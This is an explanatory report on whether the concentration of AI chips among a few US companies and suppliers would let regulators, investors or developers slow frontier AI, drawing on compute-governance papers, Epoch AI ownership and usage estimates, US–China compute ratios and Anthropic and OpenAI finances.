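# Concentrated control of AI compute and its use to slow AI development

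## The argument that a few actors could slow AI

Companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems with large numbers of specialised chips. The chips' computing capacity, or "compute", is expensive and scarce. A few companies in the United States and China own most of it, and they all get their chips from a few manufacturers. Some researchers and industry leaders conclude that the pace of AI development is easier to influence than it looks. Anyone who could persuade these companies, regulate them or cut off their chip supply might delay very capable AI by months or years, which would allow more time for safety research and for governments to prepare.

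The argument is a chain of five claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Progress at the frontier, meaning the highest level of capability reached so far, needs large amounts of compute. Estimates of how much research slows down when compute shrinks bear on this.
2. A few actors control that compute and do most of the frontier work. Counts of chips, and of spending on frontier models, can confirm or refute it.
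3. Somebody can persuade those actors, bind them by rules or cut off their supply. The evidence here is the developers' own record of restraint, the feasibility of checking caps on research compute, and the position of the chip suppliers.
4. Others would not quickly take their place. This depends on how far followers trail the leaders, how rival countries respond, and how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls.
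5. So influencing the few would delay advanced AI substantially.

Each of the first four claims can be partly true, and the length of the delay depends on how they combine. Actors who controlled 90 percent of the world's AI chips could delay development only briefly if the owners of the other 10 percent could carry on the same work within a year.

### Where the idea came from

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made an early sustained case for slowing AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She objected that people who feared AI might cause human extinction had spent a decade and a half on the technical problem of making it safe, while dismissing slowing it down as hopeless or extreme. She listed valuable technologies that societies already hold back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, human cloning and much medical research. Her list of ways to slow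 AI included reducing the available compute through sellers' choices, purchases, or regulation of production and trade.

Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce "a decent slow-down", but said she did not have much evidence for this. She was also unsure whether slowing AI in the near term was a good idea, though she leaned towards yes.

Meanwhile, governments were using control of compute for their own purposes. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations. In *Compute and AI*, the AI Now Institute wrote that actors with different incentives were all coming to see compute as a point of leverage.

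*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) gives the fullest account of why compute might serve as a point of control. It compares compute with the other inputs to an AI model, namely data, algorithms and skilled people, and identifies four properties that compute has and the others mostly lack.

- It is detectable. Frontier training takes thousands of chips in large buildings with heavy power and cooling, which satellite images can often reveal. Owners could hide some data centres underground, however, and a picture of a building does not show what its computers are running.
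- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everybody else from it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. An algorithm, once published, is free for anyone to copy. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their operations per second, memory and bandwidth. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.
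- A concentrated supply chain produces it. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the more advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines on which TSMC's most advanced production relies.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board later adopted nearly the same list in *Verification of Frontier AI*. It concluded that a system for verifying what developers do would need "buy-in from a smaller number of players".

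Sastry and colleagues did not recommend slowing AI. They treated the pace of progress as one of many things that compute policy could affect, and they disagreed among themselves about which of the policies they described were desirable. Their paper supports the claim that controlling compute is feasible, but this matters for the pace of AI only if frontier progress depends on compute.

### What developers use compute for

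Training is the stage in which a model acquires its abilities by processing large amounts of data. Its size is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Most of this growth came from companies buying more chips. Better chips explain only a small part of it, because the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years.

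Inference is running a finished model, whether for customers or inside the company. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, while a cluster of only a few can run a copy of the finished model. Serving millions of users takes much more compute. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates from around 2020 that inference accounted for 60 percent of the energy Google used for machine learning and about 90 percent of machine-learning work at Amazon's cloud business. Those estimates predate today's chatbots, so they are weak evidence of inference's current share of compute at a frontier developer.

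Developers also need compute for research before any large training run begins, because they train small models and run experiments to find out which ideas work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists this need among the considerations that bear on restricting such research. The important quantity for the pace of progress is therefore the research share, the fraction of a developer's compute that goes into making more capable models rather than serving customers or doing safety work. A developer that loses a tenth of its chips can keep its research going at full speed by serving fewer customers.

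How closely progress follows compute is harder to say. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties compute to the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The forecast assumes a fixed ratio between the two growth rates:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

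If this relation holds and compute starts to grow half as fast, the time horizon will also grow half as fast, and every later milestone will take twice as long to reach from that point. But the ratio comes only from OpenAI's models. It also attributes to compute the gains from other improvements made over the same period, such as better methods.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts a weaker effect. Limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and developers would make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. It is uncertain how much they could make up, because algorithmic research also requires compute. Sastry and colleagues note that more compute lets researchers try more designs and notice effects that appear only at scale.

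General-purpose models at the frontier depend on large amounts of compute, but not all AI does. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. A limit aimed at the largest users of compute would not restrict systems trained with that little.

### Owning chips, renting them and deciding what models do

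Most AI developers rent computing capacity over the internet from cloud providers instead of training models on their own chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, three providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated the market outside China, and most major developers of large models either belonged to one of them or had a compute partnership with one. A provider is physically able to cut off a customer's access to its chips, but the customer can look for another provider. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to escape controls based on where hardware is located or shipped.

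So a count of who owns chips can give a different picture from a count of who trains frontier models, and a rule written for one group may miss the other. People who call AI "concentrated" often mean different things as well. The essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates three of them:

- concentration of development, when a few organisations create the leading models;
- concentration of services, when a few companies host models and sell access to them;
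- concentration of control over use, when a few people decide what tasks the models perform.

Developing AI models, hosting them and setting their tasks can each be concentrated in a few hands without the others being so. A few companies might develop all the leading models and license them to thousands of hosts, or a few hosts might serve a billion people who each set their own tasks. One reader objected that the three form a chain of dependence, since a company that develops or hosts the models can cut everyone else off. The essay's author replied that hosts depend on revenue from customers and have contracts to honour. Amazon could take back its rented servers, but that would wreck its business.

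The argument that a few actors could slow AI relies on the ability of compute owners to cut others off from it. An owner that would never do this in ordinary business might still do it under a legal order. Concentration of development matters most, because developers decide when to train the next model. The millions of people who direct a chatbot's daily work have no say in that decision, so the pace of progress can depend on a few companies even when control over use is widely spread.

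### Persuading, binding or cutting off

Whether persuasion works depends on what a developer gains by racing. Grace describes a game in which two players each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. Building alone is worth −1 on average, less than the 0 each player gets if both abstain. But if the other player builds, building too is worth −6 on average and abstaining is worth −10.

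Each player therefore does best by copying the other. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. If the chance of disaster were low enough, both players would always build, and if it were high enough, neither would. In the middle range, persuading one developer to hold back achieves little unless that developer expects the others to do the same.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a related result by modeling labs that choose how much compute to give to research. The order in which the labs arrive affects who wins a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake. A lab that slows down alone falls behind. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so no lab's chance of winning changes, and the rule can account for the danger from the whole industry. This is the reasoning behind a 2026 statement by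 employees of frontier companies. More than 1,200 of them asked for tools to coordinate the pace and did not ask anyone to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

A common rule is easier to write when there are few developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that US law should regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, as it does in banking and insurance, rather than particular models or uses. They point out that a legal definition based on a model's training compute goes out of date quickly, and that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the compute that runs it. Their proposal deals broadly with the risks of frontier AI, but a regulator that wanted to control the pace of development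 would need the same list of companies.

Governments could slow AI without developers' consent by controlling the supply of chips. Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A government could cap the number of AI chips that manufacturers produce each year, which would limit the compute available for research. But a cap would also raise prices for everybody, discourage investment in new factories and give the government no say over who gets the chips. Alternatively, one or more governments could buy most of the leading chips at market price and release them to users at a chosen rate, much as some states manage oil reserves. This would allow finer control, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever ran the reserve.

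### Why a large share is not yet leverage

A company's leverage over AI development depends on how long others would need to find or build a substitute for what it supplies, and market share is only a rough guide to that. Suppose a cloud company owns 40 percent of the chips fit for frontier training and refuses to serve a certain developer. If other owners have spare capacity, the developer loses a few weeks. But if a small firm makes a part that accounts for one percent of a chip's cost and that nobody else can make, it can hold up production until a competitor learns to make the part, which might take years.

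AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* illustrates this argument with an imaginary industry of five companies. One makes processors, one writes operating systems, one collects training data, one trains base models, and one fine-tunes them. Any of the five could slow AI down, because the others would have no alternative supplier. None could stop it completely, because there are several ways to make progress. If a single company did all five jobs, only one decision-maker could slow AI down.

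In the real supply chain, hardware makers would take the longest to replace. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and new chip factories take years to build. AI developers could be replaced much faster. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, who expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would reach the same dangerous point about a year later. He also estimated that five other actors would have the capability within two years of the first. These numbers are guesses, like Grace's figure of ten leaders. Yudkowsky and Grace disagree more about the value of the delay than about its length. Yudkowsky thinks a year or two only postpones the danger. Grace thinks it could be valuable, because research continues and because politics and public opinion can change a good deal in a year.

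Yudkowsky's estimate also assumes that the followers keep their speed when the leaders slow down, which may not be true. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if they could not learn from American models and methods. If that is right, some of the developers most likely to replace the American leaders depend partly on learning from them.

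### Slowing and pausing

A pause is a temporary stop to the development of more capable models. Pacing means developing them more slowly than possible, without necessarily stopping. Grace used "slowing down" for both, and for moving effort from dangerous kinds of AI work to safer ones.

Rules for slowing AI differ in how they allocate a developer's compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several, some of which come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under one pause, all compute goes to serving customers. Under another, compute moves from capability research to safety research, and the amount serving customers stays the same. A pacing rule could instead reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. In practice, a pause can be partial. Anthropic postponed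 the main training of its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026 but continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Barnett thinks pacing AI development would require largely the same supervision as pausing it, because a government that wants to slow or steer development with high assurance must be able to see what large data centres are doing. He also doubts that limits on training compute would be enough for long. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute, so he expects governments would have to restrict some of the research itself to hold AI back for more than a few months.

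## Who owns AI chips and who uses them

A government that wanted to supervise large data centres would first have to find out whose chips are in them. Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own or use, so outsiders have to estimate both. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, maintains public estimates and finds that ownership is considerably more concentrated than use.

### Five companies own most of the chips

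Five American companies, called hyperscalers after the size of their data centres, own the most AI chips: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself, provided the equivalent of nearly four million of those. Meta owned about a tenth of the total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any of the top hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

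These figures are in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI converts each chip by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100e. The conversion doesn't account for memory, data transfer speed or software quality, so Epoch AI considers it approximate, and most accurate for training. It may overstate China's compute, because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute there, and Huawei's chips may not perform as well as their rated speed suggests.

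Ownership of AI chips scores between about 1,200 and 1,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all market shares in percent. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Google contributes 625 points and Meta about 100. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle hold some 36 percent between them, which adds 430 to 750 points depending on the split, and all other owners add perhaps 50. But the index is meant to detect power over prices, and the number of decision-makers matters more for slowing AI. A US law that bound five companies would reach about 70 percent of the world's AI chips.

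### How the ownership estimates are built

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from the makers' revenue and reported average prices, and then divides the chips among buyers. Most of the chips are Nvidia's. Nvidia does not publish each customer's share, but it has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have split that half among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3 percent to Meta through January 2025.

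The analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales are mostly from 2024 or early 2025, so Epoch's researchers compare them with what the companies later spent on buildings and equipment. This comparison led them to raise Meta's share for 2025 from 11 percent to about 13 percent. At 11 percent, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment, which is hard to believe when the company was rapidly expanding its AI work.

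They also correct for discounts, because large buyers get more chips per dollar. If hyperscalers make up a share $h$ of the market and pay a fraction $d$ less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

The factor is 1.03 to 1.06 for a market share of 50 percent and a discount of 5 to 10 percent. Chips that hyperscalers design for themselves are easier to assign to an owner. All TPUs count as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's. Huawei's AI chips count as Chinese-owned.

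Estimates of chip ownership are ranges, such as 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e for Google's TPU fleet. Oracle's holdings are less certain than those of the other hyperscalers because only one firm has published an estimate of Oracle's 2024 purchases. Nobody has a full breakdown of who owns about a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Many of these owners are smaller cloud companies, and some are running national projects supported by governments outside the United States. The estimates also assign some data centres to a single technology company even though outside investors own part of them.

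Epoch AI's figures on chip ownership exclude the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, but ownership may have begun to spread. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to customers outside the top five grew faster than its sales to those five. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own instead of rent. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, aims to deliver a gigawatt's worth in 2026, or about 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100 equivalents each, that would be 1.4 million H100 equivalents, more than Anthropic's total estimated compute at the end of 2025.

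### Use is less concentrated

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta use many of their own chips for things other than frontier AI. Google rents some to cloud customers, and both companies run large systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see.

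Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much AI compute five frontier developers used for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025. The last column compares each median estimate with 16 million H100e, one estimate of the AI chips operating worldwide at the time.

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
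| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 | – | 38% |

These September 2026 figures agree closely with earlier ones in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic's at over one million and xAI's at 0.6 to 0.7 million, and judged that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

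### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported capacity in electrical power rather than chips: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert power to H100e.

1. Decide what the power figure covers. Technology companies usually quote the power that servers and network equipment draw, without cooling and other overheads. Epoch's researchers give this reading a 90 percent chance. If the 1.9 GW covered whole facilities, OpenAI would have had just over one million H100e.
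2. Work out the power per chip. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts once its share of the server and network is included. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, takes about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A megawatt therefore runs about 690 H100e of H100s or 1,210 H100e of GB200s.
3. Estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents on contracts lasting several years, so the researchers assume that it keeps its old chips and that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling. At the end of 2025 this gives roughly three H100-generation chips for every two Blackwells, or about 945 H100e per megawatt.

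Multiplying the numbers gives

$$1{,}900\ \text{MW} \times 945\ \text{H100e per MW} \approx 1.8\ \text{million H100e}$$

The full model, which also includes some older chips and uses a range for every input, has a median of 1.74 million. As a check, the researchers divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the hourly price of renting a chip. That gave 1.64 million, with a wider interval, so the estimate does not depend on the power figure alone.

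The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. The 1.4 GW figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide only about 750 H100e per megawatt. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or capacity that arrived late in the year could explain some of this gap.

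Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's compute from the chips that Google owns. It estimated that 3.4 million of Google's five million H100e were in operation. Google's finance chief had said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to the cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest. That is 46 percent overall, or 1.58 million H100e. Epoch AI used a similar method for Meta and called its estimate of how Meta divides its compute "vibe-sy". The true order of the top four developers could well differ from the estimated one.

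### Why installation delays matter

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be in use yet, because it is still with a company that assembles servers or is waiting for a building with enough power. Chip sales are growing so fast that even a short delay greatly reduces the share of sold chips in use. By the end of 2025, makers had sold about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of these were running if chips took three months to go into service, and about 12 million if they took six. CoreWeave needed around three months to install chips in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which supports the higher figure. However, the full delay may be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips.

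OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e are 11 percent of the world's working compute if the total is 16 million, and about 15 percent if slower installation reduces it to 12 million, which is why the May article gave a range of 10 to 15 percent. The same reduction raises the five developers' combined share from 38 to 51 percent. But 51 percent is too high, because slower installation would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips. Applying the long delay to them as well lowers the five developers' total by roughly half a million H100e and their share to about 47 percent. These figures therefore still support the judgement that the five used less than half the world's compute, though only narrowly if installation was slow.

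The estimates also leave out most of the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter. OpenAI probably could not switch those chips to research, so they matter less for the pace of AI development than its other chips.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the other half to serve customers. This research and training therefore used around 0.9 million H100 equivalents, or 5 to 7 percent of the AI compute in operation. Limiting it would leave nearly all the world's AI chips available for other work, including frontier research by other developers.

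Chips can also move quickly from one user to another. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. If a rule bound only one developer and not the owners of the chips it gave up, those owners could rent them to a rival. Long contracts would slow this down, since Epoch AI notes that existing customers have already committed to much of the world's cloud capacity. The compute that the five developers don't use probably goes to smaller language-model companies, people running open-weight models, and systems for recommendations, images, biology and robotics, among others.

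### Two developers could absorb much of the supply

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. As what it calls a naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and that both growth rates continue. Their share after $t$ years is then

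$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

This comes to 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five, which Epoch's article rounds to a doubling and about 80 percent. The formula passes 100 percent shortly after five and a half years, so the growth rates have to converge before then.

The result depends heavily on the starting share. Epoch AI put the two companies' combined share at 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. Starting from 15 percent, the same growth would bring it to 31 percent after two and a half years and 63 percent after five. The difference between the growth rates matters even more. If the developers grew by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of four, a 20 percent share would reach only 43 percent in five years. One or two years of data are not enough to show which rate will last.

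Plans for 2026 and 2027 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's AI compute will rise. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the figure for 2025. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. The hyperscalers' investment is growing by about 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI expects this to increase the world's AI compute two- to threefold annually. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumed 2.25-fold growth each year from March 2025, to 100 million H100e in December 2027. If the world's compute grew at that rate and the two developers' compute still quadrupled each year, their share would double in little more than a year.

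Limits on money and chip production will probably slow the growth of the leading developers' compute. Once these developers use most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes new chips. For it to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from a level already near $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It expects the leading developers to slow their compute growth in the next few years, to dominate the industry, or both.

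If the projection is right, how much a limit on AI developers would slow AI depends on its timing. By the May estimate, a limit on OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 would have covered less than a fifth of the world's operating compute. If their share reached 80 percent, a developer trying to replace them would have far less compute left to rent.

### What the national figures measure

Estimates of the American lead in compute over China range from about 5:1 to about 15:1, mostly because they count different things.

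The five US hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies officially owned a little over one million, a ratio of 15 to 1. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, possibly more than the roughly 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought officially since 2022. Including the smuggled chips lowers the ratio to between 12 to 1 and 6 to 1. It is about 9 to 1 with 700,000 smuggled H100e, which is close to the geometric mean of Epoch AI's range.

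The American lead is smaller when measured by the compute delivered to each country. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports newer Epoch AI estimates based on customs records and chip production data. The United States received about 72 percent of the AI compute supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China received less than 10 percent, a ratio of more than 7 to 1. The American share was between 60 and 63 percent each year up to 2024 and rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), also puts the American advantage at roughly seven times.

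The claim that the United States and China together have 90 percent of the compute for frontier AI refers to where large chip clusters are located. It appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and relies on Epoch AI data from June 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) repeats the CNAS figure, so it is not independent support. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025. If the two figures are comparable, China had about 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1 in favor of the United States. The newer delivery figures give the two countries at most 82 percent together, so 90 percent may now be too high.

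National totals do not show how far apart the top laboratories in the two countries are in computing power. Comparing them would require figures on how much each laboratory uses, and Epoch AI (2026) so far covers only American developers.

| What is compared | Period | United States to China | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips companies own, without smuggling | End of 2025 | About 15 to 1 | Omits smuggled chips |
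| Chips companies own, with smuggling | End of 2025 | 6 to 1 up to 12 to 1 | Volume of smuggling |
| Compute delivered to each country | 2022 to June 2026 | More than 7 to 1 | Second-hand report |
| Location of large clusters | Mid-2025 | About 5 to 1 | Old data, two sources combined |

None of these ratios directly measures a lead in research speed, which also depends on how developers divide their compute and how much they gain from more of it. Whether a restriction is based on ownership or location matters because American companies run data centres abroad, which a US rule limited to American soil would miss. Chinese companies also rent American-owned chips outside China, which US export controls still allowed in early 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a customer of Oracle. China's 5 percent does not include this rented compute, which an American company could cut off.

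## Who pays for and produces frontier models

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips partly because they could not easily have paid for the data centres. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, the 1.9 GW that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion, while its annualised revenue that August was $13 billion.

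The cloud companies pay up front and recover the money through rent. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the hyperscalers' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was on course for $770 billion for the full year and over $1 trillion in 2027. This spending grows by about 70 percent a year, so the 2026 projection implies roughly $450 billion in 2025. Some of the money goes to non-AI uses, such as Amazon's warehouses.

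In June, Epoch AI expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. In October, Meta was seeking as much as $95 billion from investors, and SpaceX signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If investors lost confidence, compute could grow more slowly even if nobody had decided to slow AI. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth.

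### How reliable the revenue figures are

Anthropic published its accounts in a filing in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. US rules require an audit of the annual figures in such a filing, but not of the interim ones. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so outsiders know its finances mostly from company statements and press reports.

Anthropic's figures below come from its filings, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss*. OpenAI's figures come from You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) and Epoch AI's May article on compute use. A run rate is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.

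| Figure | Amount | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Audited annual accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI's run rate, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Outside figure, no published accounts |
| OpenAI's cloud spending, 2025 | $16 billion | Press reports |
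| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | $50 billion | President's testimony about plans |

Estimates based on press reports can be far from the actual figures. Epoch AI used a report in The Information about Anthropic's internal projections, which put the company's 2025 costs at about $9.7 billion. Anthropic's accounts show an operating loss of $8.1 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, which implies costs of about $12.6 billion. A legal settlement explains $1.5 billion of the difference.

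Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 is also misleading, because some $72 billion of it is an accounting charge. The company's rising value made its convertible notes worth more to the investors holding them, and the increase was recorded as a loss. The operating result is a better guide to whether Anthropic's revenue covers its costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. A developer that lost a major supplier would face the same high prices, if it could find the capacity at all.

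### What investors and cloud companies can influence

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $23 billion. After the share sale in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Their shares carry no votes. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Anyone who wants Anthropic to slow down therefore has to persuade its founders more than its shareholders.

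Cloud companies have more influence as suppliers and sellers. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $45 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales through these three companies' cloud marketplaces provided 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A cloud company could damage Anthropic's research and sales by cutting it off.

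But the cloud company would lose rent, sales fees and much of the value of its investment. Amazon's stake alone was worth about $159 billion at the offer price. Chip suppliers have a similar interest in Anthropic's growth. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Broadcom guarantees debt that pays for chips Anthropic rents. These companies could slow Anthropic, but they would probably do so only under a legal order or for a strong reason of their own.

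Anthropic's commitments also make slowing down expensive for the company. They came to about $900 billion by November, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. At the third quarter's pace, a year's revenue would be $68 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that the company would go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold annual growth but grew only fivefold.

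Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The public share sale brought in another $91.6 billion before fees, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*, on top of the $26 billion from the technology companies. Anthropic could probably pay its bills through a pause of several months, and investors could not stop its research within a year by refusing it new money.

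OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*. It has also become less dependent on Microsoft by signing cloud contracts with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Any one supplier now has less power over OpenAI, but a rule binding all the hyperscalers would still cover most of its compute.

### Which companies have set the records

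The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for even a third as long as GPT-4.

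Those are changes in the leading model, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. The records below run from August 2025 to June 2026 and are based on Epoch AI's published scores. Where several models came out on the same day, only the highest-scoring one is listed.

| Release | Model | Developer | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
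| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 | 147.4–157.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.4 | 150.9–160.4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 | 152.2–161.4 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 |
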